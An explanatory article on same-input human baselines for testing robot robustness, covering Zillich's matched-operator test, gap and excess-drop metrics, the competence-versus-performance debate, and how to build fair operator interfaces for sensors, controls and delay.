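# Same-input human baselines for testing the robustness of robots

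## What is a same-input human baseline?

A same-input human baseline is the performance of people who control a robot using only the sensor data that the robot's software receives. It helps to find out why a robot failed. For example, a closed glass door might block a wheeled robot on its way to a room at the end of an office corridor. The robot has a camera and a laser rangefinder, which measures distance by timing reflected light. Most of the laser light passes through the glass, so the readings look like open floor, and the robot drives up to the door and stops. A person in another building then takes over the robot in the same spot, using only the camera picture and the laser readings. She notices a door handle that seems to hang in mid-air, works out that there must be glass around it, and steers the robot back to a side passage. The sensor data contained everything she needed, so missing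 information cannot explain why the software got stuck.

A policy is the software that turns a robot's observations into actions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training a policy on up to 96 two-armed robots. The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. It receives images from one head camera and two wrist cameras, along with the joint positions, and outputs small changes in joint position for both arms.

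In teleoperation, a person (the operator) steers the robot from a distance. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), which deals with ground robots on rough terrain, describes this as a control loop of operator, robot and environment, in which the operator learns about the terrain only through an interface. The robot can also exist in a simulator, a program that computes how its body would move in a virtual scene and what its sensors would register there. In a simulated teleoperation test, software and people each control the same simulated robot through the same sensor feed and commands. The experimenter can put the glass door in the same place for both, as often as necessary.

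A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that laboratories can compare their results. Many benchmarks measure only whether a policy succeeds under normal conditions. Robustness is how well its performance holds up under disturbances, which are deliberate changes to the scene, the sensors or the task. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) halved the brightness of the policy's camera images and, in simulation, also turned the head camera by up to 30 degrees to either side. If success drops under such a change, the policy's score alone cannot show whether the policy is fragile or whether a person given the same images would do no better.

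### Zillich's proposal of 2012

Michael Zillich set out the idea of a matched operator in a four-page position paper, *My Robot is Smarter than Your Robot* (2012). The paper appeared in *Revisiting Turing and His Test*, the symposium proceedings edited by Müller and Ayesh (2012).

Zillich began by complaining that robots of the time could flip pancakes, fetch beer or play pool, but nobody could say which of them was the smartest. Laboratories put a lot of work into these machines, ran them a few times at conferences and fairs, shot videos, and then shelved or dismantled them. Zillich granted that the engineers had found interesting solutions, but objected that they had not explored where those solutions stopped working. Competitions such as RoboCup tested whole robots, but the organisers took the arena apart afterwards and kept changing the rules, and the outcome depended a good deal on a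 team's size, money and leadership. Repeatable benchmarks existed, but most tested only one ability, such as grasping or path planning.

Zillich proposed a test with a scene (simulated, to begin with), a robot, an operator and a human interrogator. The robot carries out a task, such as fetching an item or following a person, either under its own software or under the operator's control. The operator works from "precisely the same sensor data" as the software, so if the robot has only a laser rangefinder and bumpers, the operator gets no picture. The interrogator assigns the tasks and adds obstacles, such as cables on the floor, closed glass doors or stubborn people. If the interrogator cannot tell from the performance whether software or a person is in control, the robot counts as intelligent with respect to that task.

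The operator is also limited by the robot's body. Zillich mentions the PR2, a research robot whose wheeled base can move in any direction but cannot get over a cable. A person at the controls could not get it over the cable either. If the only route crosses the cable, the software and the operator will both fail, so the interrogator can learn something about the software only when there is a way around.

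Difficulty rises in stages. In stage 1 the environment is clean and static, and stage 2 adds unforeseen obstacles and changing light. The final stages take place in a physical mock-up of the simulated scenes, where stage 4 repeats the easy conditions. Anyone could download the simulator, while the physical test would be an annual competition with the same rules every year. In Zillich's example, a laboratory could then report that its robot is safe at stage 1 of fetch-and-carry and fails stage 2 in 20% of cases.

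All of this depends on a much better simulator than those available in 2012. Zillich wanted photo-realistic images that reproduce the faults of real cameras, such as lens flare and poor handling of very bright and very dark areas, because existing simulators drew scenes too cleanly. He also wanted highly realistic physics and simulated people who give instructions in ordinary language, hand things over and get in the way. Such a simulator could run slower than real time, which he considered acceptable as long as testers scale the computing time of the robot's software to match. But testers can't scale a human operator's thinking time in the same way. At half speed, the operator gets two seconds to think for every simulated second, and Zillich does not discuss how that would affect the comparison.

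Zillich wanted two scores. The first is a pass rate, the percentage of runs in which the robot completes the task. A program can count this, so developers can check their progress at any time. The second measures indistinguishability. Several interrogators judge whether a robot or an operator carried out a run, and the score depends on how often they are wrong. This takes many people's time, so Zillich would do it only occasionally, for instance at the annual competition. He would also record the operators' runs once and reuse them for every later robot. This saves work, but it conflicts with the interrogator's freedom to place obstacles, because a new obstacle invented on the day has no human run to compare with. The organisers would have to fix the obstacles beforehand.

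Zillich's pass rate measures the robot's performance alone, and people enter into it only through the judges. A same-input human baseline, as meant here, is simpler. It compares the operators' success rate with the robot's and does not need a judge. Zillich comes close to this idea in his conclusion, where he describes a robot's intelligence as the capability to perform as well as a teleoperating human on a given task.

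To illustrate the scores, he made up a robot with a laser rangefinder and a camera but no arm and no ability to communicate. It can drive around, follow a person and look for objects, but it cannot carry things, open doors or act as a guide. In stage 1 it drives at random with perfect success, and the interrogators cannot tell it from a person driving at random. On a real floor under equally easy conditions it does slightly worse, because the simulator did not model details such as wheel friction. Small obstacles on the floor lower the pass rate, and the indistinguishability score also falls quickly, because the robot gets stuck in places with an obvious way out.

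None of this is data, and Zillich also gives no measurements for his remark that the more advanced robot vacuum cleaners generally match a person steering the same machine. The example is still useful because it separates the difficulty of the surroundings from the robot's own failings, which a pass rate mixes together. Clutter makes driving harder for everybody, but a robot that sits trapped next to an open gap has failed where a person with the same readings would have got out.

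### What Zillich took from Harnad, and what he dropped

The model for the proposal was the Total Turing Test, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991). In Alan Turing's original 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Harnad objected that people can do much more than type, such as recognise, handle and describe objects. He therefore asked for a robot that can do everything real people can do, among real objects and people, in a way that a person cannot distinguish from how humans do it.

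His reasons were philosophical. He wanted to know what justifies believing that another body has a mind, and he thought behaviour was the only possible justification, for robots and people alike. He considered typed conversation too weak a test because of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The man's replies could pass the typed test even though he doesn't understand the conversation.

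Harnad tried to run the same argument on a machine that appears to see. If the man inside receives only the output of the machine's sensors, he is not doing everything the machine does, so his failure to see proves nothing about the machine. If he looks at the objects himself, he does see, and the argument fails. A man who receives only sensor output is in much the same position as Zillich's operator. The one large difference is that Searle's man has to follow the machine's rules, while the operator ignores them and applies human judgement to the same data. Harnad also insisted that no test of this kind, however complete, can guarantee that a mind is present.

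Zillich kept the human judge, the standard of indistinguishability and the requirement that the candidate act in a world of objects and people. He dropped the requirement that it do everything a person can, because engineers design robots for particular jobs and he saw no point in failing a robot without a gripper for not picking things up. He also set aside the question of whether the candidate has a mind and settled for what he called a pragmatic definition of intelligence. Most importantly here, his human operator senses and acts through the robot, whereas the people in Harnad's test use their own eyes and hands. This makes Zillich's test one of control software rather than of whole creatures.

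Harnad had already argued against testing one task at a time. He wrote that settling for "toy" fragments of human ability would be like devising laws of motion that hold only for some objects in some situations, when endless wrong laws would fit those cases. Harnad's *Minds, Machines and Turing* puts such fragments at the bottom of a scale, as t1. Above them are T2 (typed conversation), T3 (everything a person can outwardly do) and T4 (the internal workings as well). A robot that passes Zillich's test for vacuum cleaning would be at t1. This is a good objection if the aim is a theory of the mind, but it has much less force when the question is whether a particular robot can cope with glass doors. Part of it still applies, because success with the obstacles on a list is weak evidence about other obstacles.

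### What became of the test

Zillich acknowledged three obstacles. Simulators had to become considerably more realistic, and he hoped the games industry would help. The interface through which laboratories would plug in their robots needed careful design to cover all the abilities under test. He thought the biggest challenge might be defining the environments, tasks and stages, which he left to the research community as a whole. Two of his pictures hint at what the finished test would look like. In one, a person steers a simulated robot in Gazebo, a simulator of the time; in the other, the real robot does the same fetch-and-carry task by itself. The pictures illustrate how realistic the simulation was, but they are not a same-body comparison of person and software, because the person controlled a simulated robot and the software controlled a real one.

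Nobody appears to have built the complete test in the fourteen years since, though parts of it have appeared separately. Researchers have used or proposed human judges for navigation in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021), for conversational robots in *AI or Human?* (2025) and for animated characters in *React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025). *Butter-Bench* (2025) again restricted the human operators, having three people steer a robot through a web interface with the same tools as the language models under test.

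### Body, sensors, controls and time

A comparison between a person and a policy can be fair in one respect and unfair in another. The four things to match are the robot's body, the sensor data, the controls and the time allowed.

The robot's body is the easiest thing to match between human and policy, and many "human teleoperation" baselines guarantee only that match. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, six operators controlled the same model of robot as the policy, and each made 20 attempts at each of five tasks. The final policies succeeded more often than the operators on all five. Their results would count as a same-input baseline only if the operators saw nothing but the images from the head camera and the two wrist cameras. In *Teleopit* (2026), the human success rate is a by-product of collecting training data. A teleoperated humanoid put a bottle into a box in 96 of 100 attempts,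 and two policies trained on the successful recordings later succeeded in 18 and 19 of 20 attempts.

A body-matched baseline is a human baseline on the same robot in which the operator may see or sense more than the policy does. It is good evidence that the hardware can do the job when a person operates it, but not that the policy's cameras provided enough information.

In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026) let their operator see the whole workspace while steering a small robot that pushes boxes into a bin, although the policy had only a single front-facing camera. They call giving the operator this wider view common practice. They then collected a second set of demonstrations in which the operator saw only the live stream from that camera. Their aim was to train better policies rather than to measure people, but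 the second arrangement is close to what a same-input baseline requires. A strict test would also have to shrink the operator's picture to 96 by 72 pixels, the size at which the policy's network takes in each frame. The policy can also have information that the person lacks, for instance when it receives exact joint positions that never appear on the operator's screen.

A policy and a human operator have nearly the same controls when the policy sends speed commands to two wheels and the operator pushes a joystick. Matching the controls is harder for a robot with two arms. A policy can adjust every joint of both arms at once, which nobody can do by hand, so the operator needs a device that translates human movements into joint movements. If the device is clumsy, the human score drops for reasons unrelated to perception or judgement.

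Time covers both the limit for the whole task and the pause allowed before each command. The box-pushing policy issues a command five times a second, and few people could make a fresh decision at that rate. An experimenter can make the simulator wait for the operator, or keep it running and accept that people react slowly. Either choice is defensible, but it changes what the result means. If the person at the glass door succeeds after studying a frozen picture for up to ten minutes, while the policy has a fifth of a second, we know that the picture contained enough information but not whether anyone could have used it in the time the policy had.

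## What does it show when the human succeeds and the machine fails?

It shows that the machine did worse than its inputs allow. To see why, let H(c) be the human success rate under some condition c, such as a closed glass door, and let M(c) be the machine's success rate under the same condition. Let B(c) be the best rate that any controller could reach with the same inputs and controls. A controller is anything that turns the robot's sensor readings into commands, including software that nobody has written yet. A person with a joystick is one such controller, so B(c) is at least as high as H(c). Subtracting M(c) from both gives:

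B(c) − M(c) ≥ H(c) − M(c)

The right-hand side is the human-machine gap. If it is above zero, the machine falls short of what its inputs allow by at least that much, even if B(c) is unknown.

The human operator has to work under the same time limit as the controller, because the score of an operator who could pause the simulator is not a lower bound on what a controller that can't pause could achieve.

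### How much the sensors allow

B(c) has a formal counterpart in robotics. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) studies the highest expected reward that any policy can reach with a given sensor, even a policy that uses every past reading and unlimited computing power. If the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the success rate. The expected reward of any existing policy, or of a human operator, is a lower bound on this maximum. The paper derives an upper bound, which no policy can exceed.

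For a single decision, their bound depends on how well the robot could do without its sensor and on how much information the readings carry about its surroundings. Suppose a robot stands at a fork where only one of two corridors is open, each with equal probability. A blind guess succeeds half the time, and one bit of information would be enough to identify the open corridor. If the readings carry only 0.1 bit, neither software nor a person using them can succeed more than about 68% of the time. If they carry no information, the limit falls to 50%.

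The calculation requires a finite set of actions and a model that gives the probability of each sensor reading in each situation. Engineers can write such a model for a simple rangefinder, but it is hard to see how anyone would write one for camera images of an office corridor. For those images, human operators can supply a lower bound, which may show that a sensor is good enough but cannot show that it is too poor.

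Success doesn't always mean that the sensor helped, either. In another of their examples, a robot must reach a goal in a row of five positions, one of which is lava. Going left, right and right again leads to the goal from every safe starting position, so the robot can succeed even if its sensor reports positions at random. Similarly, an operator who has memorised a building could steer through it with a useless camera.

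### The excess drop

A gap under a disturbance may have existed before anyone added the disturbance. The excess drop corrects for this by comparing how much each side loses. With 0 for the clean condition, it is:

[M(0) − M(c)] − [H(0) − H(c)]

The first bracket is the machine's loss and the second is the human's. Rearranging the four terms gives:

[H(c) − M(c)] − [H(0) − M(0)]

The excess drop equals the gap under the disturbance minus the gap in the clean condition. The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works.

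| Condition | Machine | Human | Gap | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 98% | 3 points | |
| Glass door | 40% | 90% | 50 points | 47 points |
| Fogged camera | 20% | 25% | 5 points | 2 points |

The glass door costs the machine 55 points and the human 8, which leaves an excess drop of 47. Since people succeed in 90% of runs with the same readings, the result points to the policy. The fogged camera hurts the machine even more, with a loss of 75 points, but the human loses 73. This result does not point to the policy, and the sensor may be to blame. (With few runs, a difference of two points could also be chance.)

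The policy could still be at fault, though. B(c) for the fogged camera is at least 25% and could be far higher. If a new policy trained on foggy pictures succeeded in 70% of runs, that would show that the sensor was adequate and that people are bad at using it.

The gap and the excess drop measure different things. Another machine might score 60% in the clean condition and 52% with the glass door, against the same human scores. Its gap would be 38 points in both conditions, so its excess drop would be zero. The policy does poorly even without the glass door, and the door lowers its score no more than it lowers the humans'. A buyer choosing a robot for a building full of glass doors should look at the success rate and the gap, while an engineer studying the door's effect on the machine should look at the excess drop.

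### When people do badly

A low human score does not prove that a task is infeasible. People may fail because the controls are clumsy, because they had no practice or because they lost interest. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured how well people solve a set of abstract visual puzzles, reports that its average scores reflect what a paid internet worker typically does at the given rate of pay, and that different pay, time pressure or recruitment might have changed them. Whether any human can solve a puzzle is a separate question. B(c) must be at least as high as the best operator's true success rate, so that rate is more informative about B(c) than the average is.

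Even a good operator may not reach the robot's limit. *SAPS* (2026) blended people's commands with those of a pretrained vision-language-action model in three ways. On a physical robot, all three succeeded significantly more often than teleoperation alone, but in simulation only one did. The hardware result shows that a robot can do more than an unaided person can make it do. The blended controller would give a strict lower bound on B(c) only if it also used no inputs beyond the policy's own. Feasibility therefore needs separate evidence, which some benchmarks provide by other means.

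Guides for people who train robots contain an informal version of the same-input test. Hobbyists and researchers use the LeRobot software library to teleoperate a robot, record the runs, train a policy on them and deploy it. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* gives the rule of thumb that a person should be able to do the task by looking only at the camera images. Each saved demonstration consists of camera video and the operator's actions, according to Hugging Face's overview of the library. So if the operator looks straight at the table and reaches for a cup that the cameras can't see, the recording contains a movement with no visible cause, and the policy can't learn when to make it.

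Barbarika's *Datasets Best Practices* recommends the same check and adds that if a person could not control the robot from the camera feeds, the robot can't learn from them either. This is sensible advice about where to put cameras but too strong as a general claim, because many policies also receive exact joint positions, and a network may pick up faint image patterns that people overlook. A failed check is a good reason to move the camera, but it doesn't prove that the task is impossible.

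### What the operator already knows

Even if a person passes the camera check, training may still fail. Hugging Face suggests recording at least 50 demonstrations for a first grasping task, with ten for each location of the object, whereas the person has been picking things up since infancy. Likewise, the operator who spotted the glass door had seen thousands of doors and knew that a handle must be attached to something. Her success shows that the camera picture was enough for someone with that knowledge, but not that the policy could have acquired the knowledge from its training data.

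When the human succeeds and the policy fails, the gap alone doesn't show whether the policy learned badly from good data or learned as much as anyone could from data that lacked the relevant examples, such as glass doors. *The Missing Touch* (2026) offers some evidence that the data can hold a policy back. It describes a teleoperation device that lets operators feel where the robot's fingers touch an object. The researchers fine-tuned one pretrained model separately on two sets of demonstrations of rolling a peg, one recorded with this feedback and one without. They then ran each policy until it had succeeded 12 times. The policy trained on the recordings with feedback needed 13 attempts (92.3%), and the other needed 19 (63.2%). These percentages are rough, since the policies failed only one and seven times, but better demonstrations seem to have produced a better policy from the same starting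 model.

An engineer needs to know why the machine failed in order to fix it, because missing examples call for more recordings, while a poor learning method calls for a change to the network or its training. The engineer can't tell which is the cause from the human score, but might be able to by testing a second policy trained on glass doors.

### When the scores are equal

Equal scores don't prove that a policy is robust. In the fog example, the scores are close because both sides fail, but scores can also be close because the test is easy. In *Teleopit*, the similar scores of operators and policies all came from one undisturbed bottle task. The policies also handled bottles of other shapes and appearances without further training, but these were demonstrations without success rates or human runs for comparison.

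Even if a policy also matched the operators at the glass door, we couldn't infer that it would cope with a mirror, though people who can get around a glass door usually can. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*, a blog post, relays a similar argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. When a person manages one sophisticated task, others may reasonably assume that he can manage many more, but a machine's success at the same task is no sign of such general competence. The policy might have learned to turn left at that spot in the corridor, and its success rate would look the same until someone moved the door.

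### Firestone on performance and competence

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, warned against reading too much into machine failures. He borrowed a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Infants stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface, so they know something about gravity, but they still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

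A fair comparison can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tract is unsuitable. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that apes lack the ability to learn grammar.

One of Firestone's recommendations is to place people under the machine's constraints. Image-recognition networks had labelled certain patterns of noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, which looked absurd to people, but the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of choice, they agreed with the networks more often than chance. A same-input test applies this idea to robots by making the operator use the robot's sensors and body instead of her own eyes and hands.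 If she then fails as often as the policy, her earlier advantage came from seeing or reaching more, whereas continued success rules out that explanation.

His example of a difference that survives comes from Kim, Ricci and Serre, who trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. The networks stayed at or near chance. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was no better than chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the researchers had ruled out sharpness of vision as an explanation.

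Firestone also argues that a comparison can be unfair even when people and machines get identical material. In one study, people's accuracy at recognising objects collapsed suddenly as image patches shrank, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen those patches by testing people. When another team chose patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed in the same way. Robot tests face a similar problem, since people tend to think up disturbances that people can cope with. Turning the camera picture upside down would trouble most operators, yet a programmer can correct it with one line of code. The gap between human and robot performance on each disturbance is still valid, but the average gap depends on who chose the disturbances.

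Firestone asked whether machines resemble human minds and set the engineering question aside. A robot stuck in front of a glass door is useless to its owner whether the fault lies in its competence or its performance. The difference between the two questions is clearer under a definition by Harding and Sharadin. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate awareness in artificial systems, cites them as saying that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under appropriate conditions when it "tries". In a robustness test, the disturbance is the condition of interest, so nobody can excuse the failure by calling the glass door an inappropriate condition.

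### Replies and extensions

The distinction between competence and performance is still useful for finding out what went wrong. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) applied it to language models and defined competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They describe several ways a competent model can fail. The test may demand an irrelevant skill, the model may get too little computation per answer, or one mechanism inside the network may interfere with another.

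Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled sentences with clauses nested inside each other better than language models did. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. Once he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also warns about comparing people and models that have had unequal instructions and practice.

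The same thing could happen with robots. If operators get five practice runs with glass doors and the policy's training included none, the inequality still holds, because a practised operator is also a controller. But part of the gap would come from the practice. An experimenter can test for such causes one at a time, for example by fine-tuning the policy on the same five practice runs or by pausing the simulator while the policy computes. If one of these changes raises the machine's score at the glass door from 40% to 85%, the obstacle was a lack of practice or of computing time, depending on which change was made.

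Other authors are less confident that fair testing settles much. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* accepts Firestone's criteria and concludes that it remains unclear whether image-recognition networks differ from human vision or whether unfair comparisons make them look different. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* objects that critics often score machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. A same-input baseline avoids at least this mistake, provided that the experimenters measure people's performance instead of assuming that they would succeed.

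The human's success also doesn't show how the machine ought to solve the problem. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn that a mechanism can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. Earlier work had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback connections, which send signals back to earlier stages of processing, but their experiments indicated that these might not be necessary. The operator at the glass door reasoned from the handle, but a policy might succeed by detecting reflections, or by backing away whenever the wheels turn and the picture stays the same.

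## How can a person be given the same inputs as a robot?

Strictly speaking, a person can't be given the same inputs as a robot, because a robot's policy takes in arrays of numbers that a person can't perceive directly. An experimenter therefore has to build an interface that turns the robot's sensor data into pictures, sounds or pushes against the hand, and turns the person's hand movements into robot commands.

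The comparison can be fair even with this channel, because the drawing software, the person and the joystick software together count as one controller. Their success rate is therefore a lower bound on B(c), the best possible rate. The bound fails if the channel gives the person information that the robot's sensors did not deliver, or sends commands that the policy could not have given. If the channel loses information or slows the person down, the bound still holds, but the human score drops and may hide a weakness in the policy.

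### Recording what the policy receives

The experimenter first has to log the policy's input just before it enters the network, because software often crops, shrinks or compresses the camera pictures on the way there, as with the box-pushing robot. The log should also include details that are easy to forget, such as the written instruction, the joint positions, the policy's last command and which frames arrived late or not at all. To check the log, the experimenter can feed it back into the policy with any random choices fixed. If the policy doesn't produce the same commands as before, something is missing from the log.

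Default settings are a poor guide to what inputs a robot received. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) connected general-purpose language models to simulated and real robots for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. By default, their software could send three camera frames per turn, but it sent only one in every published run. An experimenter who designed a human display around the default could have shown people three times as many pictures as the models got.

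### Laser scans, joint angles and forces

A laser rangefinder outputs a list of distances, one for each direction. A person would struggle to steer using this list, but a program can draw it as a view from above, with the robot at the centre and each distance r at angle a plotted as a dot at (r cos a, r sin a). The drawing adds no information about the robot's surroundings, since the program computes it from the readings alone. But it makes walls easy to see, so people would probably score far higher with the drawing than with the list.

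Small choices in the drawing can change what the operator learns from it. If 500 pixels stand for ten metres, each pixel covers two centimetres and finer detail disappears. Smoothing the picture may delete the few dots that come from a glass door, because isolated dots look like errors. Joining neighbouring dots with a line may draw a wall across an open gap. Leaving old dots on the screen while the robot moves turns the drawing into a map, which gives the operator a memory that the policy may lack.

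Joint angles require some geometry. Take a flat arm with two links of 30 and 25 cm, raised by 40 degrees at the shoulder and bent back by 70 degrees at the elbow. The hand is then at:

x = 30 cos 40° + 25 cos(40° − 70°) ≈ 44.6 cm

y = 30 sin 40° + 25 sin(40° − 70°) ≈ 6.8 cm

Few people could work out an arm's pose from its joint angles while steering, especially since many robot arms have seven joints. A program can do it many times a second and show the arm as a stick figure. It is fair for the program to use the link lengths, even though they are not sensor readings, because they are fixed and a policy can learn them in training. The figure is less precise than the joint readings, however. When the arm is fully stretched, a shoulder movement of 0.1 degrees shifts the hand by about a millimetre, which may be less than a pixel on the operator's screen, while the policy receives the exact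 number. For fine work, such as putting a peg in a hole, the display would need a zoomed view or the numbers themselves.

The experimenter can show a force as a number or a bar, or turn it into vibration or a push against the operator's hand. A push is closest to ordinary touch, but it doesn't help everyone. In *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, Varga and Haidegger had five people guide a loop along a wire with a surgical research robot. Feeling the forces generally helped the experienced operators, but it made the task more mentally demanding for novices, who struggled to interpret them. The study is small and gives no figures, so it only suggests that force feedback may need its own training. The forces must also come from the robot's sensor. A simulator can calculate every contact exactly, so an experimenter could easily send the operator perfect values while the policy gets noisy ones.

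### One picture, two kinds of viewer

People can view a robot's camera pictures directly, but the same flaw in a picture can affect people and machines differently. *Image Quality Assessment for Embodied AI* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that noise and compression bother people without affecting machines' tasks, while changes in brightness and contrast affect the tasks without bothering people. The researchers collected 1,230 pictures of robot tasks and made 36,900 damaged copies, using 30 types of damage at five strengths. They set the strengths so that each level would look equally bad to people. Then 15 models that answer in text and 15 VLAs responded to the originals and the copies, and a copy counted as good if the response hardly changed. No people did the tasks, so the database can't confirm the claim about people.

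If the contrast holds, an experimenter who compresses the operator's video to save bandwidth but gives the policy the original frames puts the operator at a needless disadvantage. Sending both the compressed video would match their inputs, though the compression may still hurt the operator more.

Experimenters may brighten a dark picture for the operator, because the brightening program uses only the pixels that the policy also had. If people succeed with the brightened picture and the policy fails with the dark one, the sensor data were good enough for the task. Brightening the policy's pictures too may then fix the failure.

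Marks drawn on top of a picture can help or mislead. Berman and colleagues put a green crosshair in the centre of the camera view of a real four-legged robot steered by the language model Claude Opus 4.6. In one run, the model's written reasoning used the crosshair to infer that the robot was facing too far right, and the model corrected its course. In another, the reasoning treated a small trash can as out of the way because it appeared to the left of the crosshair. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. The crosshair added no information about the hallway or the can, yet it seems to have changed how the model used the picture. People might make the same mistake, so it is worth trying several displays before the real test.

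### Shutting out every other view

The operator must not see the robot through a window or on a second screen. Motor noise or the experimenter's expression can also reveal that a wheel is stuck. A separate room, headphones and an experimenter who stays silent prevent most of these leaks. In a simulator, the most likely leak is the overview window that lets developers watch the scene from any angle.

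*Evaluating the Effects of Limited Perception on Interactive Decisions*, a 2013 Edinburgh study by Valtazanos and Ramamoorthy, measured what people lose when they can see only what a robot sees. Forty people used a game controller to steer a NAO, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall. They first did the task while watching the whole arena, then repeated it with only the robot's view on a screen.

In the first task, a second robot chose one of two targets at random and walked towards it under its own software. Each of the 20 participants had to work out which target it was heading for and steer to the other. When participants had only the camera picture, average speed fell from 86.6 to 76.7 millimetres per second, and collisions fell from four to two in 100 runs.

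In the second task, 30 people controlled a goalkeeper against a robot that took penalties by itself. They let in 71 of 150 shots with the full view and 90 of 150 with the restricted one. With the restricted view, about two thirds of them saved fewer shots than before, and only four saved more.

Valtazanos and Ramamoorthy concluded that a limited view matters little in a simple task and more against an opponent. The penalty results support the claim about opponents, but the claim about simple tasks is less certain. Average speed in the simple task fell by 11%, and their statistical test gave evidence only against the claim that at least three quarters of the participants had got worse. The participants had also just done the same five target layouts with the full view, so they could have remembered where the targets were.

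The first task comes close to matching the inputs, because the operator had the robot's body and camera and could turn its head to look around. The penalty task matches them less closely, because the screen also showed a map with both robots' estimates of their own positions, and the striker's estimate presumably came from the striker's sensors rather than the goalkeeper's. According to the abstract, people performed worse than an autonomous robot with the same restrictions. But the paper gives no score for an autonomous goalkeeper, so readers can't calculate the gap between human and robot.

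The operator should also have the same control over the camera as the policy. In the penalty task, software kept the goalkeeper's head turned towards the ball. In *TAVIS*, a benchmark for robots that control their own gaze, operators instead turned the robot's head by turning their own in a virtual-reality headset (Spigler, 2026). A marker in the centre of the view kept their eyes still, so their head movements showed where they were looking. Averaged over five tasks, policies trained with this movable camera had success rates 8 to 26 percentage points higher than policies trained with a fixed one, even though the fixed camera saw the whole workspace. These scores are for policies, but people would probably benefit from a movable camera too.

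### Memory and briefing

Some policies react only to the latest image, while an operator also remembers earlier ones from the same run. This doesn't invalidate the bound, because a better policy could store past readings too. Memory from earlier runs does invalidate it, unless the policy can also use those runs, because an operator who hit the glass door yesterday knows something that isn't in today's sensor data. The simplest remedy is to let each operator see each layout only once.

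The machine can also have the advantage in memory. In the Anthropic tests with camera pictures, the models kept all earlier frames of a run, which no person could recall in detail. A fair display would let the operator scroll back. But this may make little difference. On the robot-arm tasks, Berman and colleagues kept only the first ten turns and the last six or twelve, and only Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. They had to keep the first turn because without it the models lost track of basic conventions and got stuck in loops. The human equivalent of that turn is an instruction sheet that stays on the screen.

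The briefing should give the person the same task and the same definition of success as the robot. In one of Anthropic's tests, a four-legged robot had to walk to within a metre of a table, and it most often failed by stopping too early. A person who hadn't been told about the one-metre limit could easily fail in the same way. The briefing also shouldn't include hints that the robot's policy didn't get, such as a warning about glass doors.

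### From hand movements to robot commands

The operator's commands should have the same form, limits and rate as the policy's. If the policy can drive the robot at no more than half a metre per second, the joystick should have the same limit. Otherwise the operator may succeed because of the extra speed.

Even with the right limits, the control device has a large effect on the score. *TeleOpBench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of controlling a simulated two-armed humanoid with dexterous hands, in a study with four participants and ten tasks. The average success rate was 49% with a single camera that tracked the operator's body, 84% with a virtual-reality headset, 89% with an exoskeleton worn on the arms and 98% with a motion-capture suit and gloves. On a physical robot, the averages were 42%, 83%, 83% and 98%, in the same order.

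Success on some tasks depended almost completely on the device. Nobody managed to pass a ball from one robot hand to the other with the camera or the headset, because one of the operator's hands hid the other from the tracking system. The success rate was 80% with the exoskeleton and 100% with the suit. If a policy passed the ball in 80% of runs, the same policy would have a human-machine gap of minus 80 points against the headset, zero against the exoskeleton and plus 20 against the suit.

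For a lower bound on B(c), the right choice is the best available device that stays within the policy's limits. Time limits also need care, because a slow device can turn successes into failures. Picking up a cube took 35 seconds on average with the tracking camera and 7 with the suit. Every attempt with either device succeeded, but a 30-second limit would have made many of the camera attempts fail. The choice of device matters less when the commands are high-level, as in Butter-Bench's web interface.

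### Delay and pace

Operators see the robot's surroundings slightly late, and their commands also take time to arrive. Some delay remains even when the software is set to add none. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) had 25 people drive a simulated car remotely. Before adding any delay, they measured about 413 milliseconds between a steering movement and the visible response on the screen. A policy that received its pictures directly from the same simulator could respond up to four tenths of a second sooner. The experimenter should measure the operator's delay and add the same amount to the policy's.

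Trautmannsheimer and colleagues then added 100 or 300 milliseconds of delay and reduced the video quality. With 300 milliseconds and moderately compressed video, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best condition. They could not show this for heavily compressed video at the same delay. The estimated crash rate was 2.3 times as high with 300 added milliseconds as with 100, but crashes were rare and the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 7.6. The drivers also corrected their steering more often with the longer delay.

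Software can be much more sensitive. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) used a simple lane-keeping program as the remote driver and ran each condition 30 times.

| Added video delay | Added control delay | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 ms | 100% |
| 75 ms | 0 ms | 93% |
| 150 ms | 0 ms | 50% |
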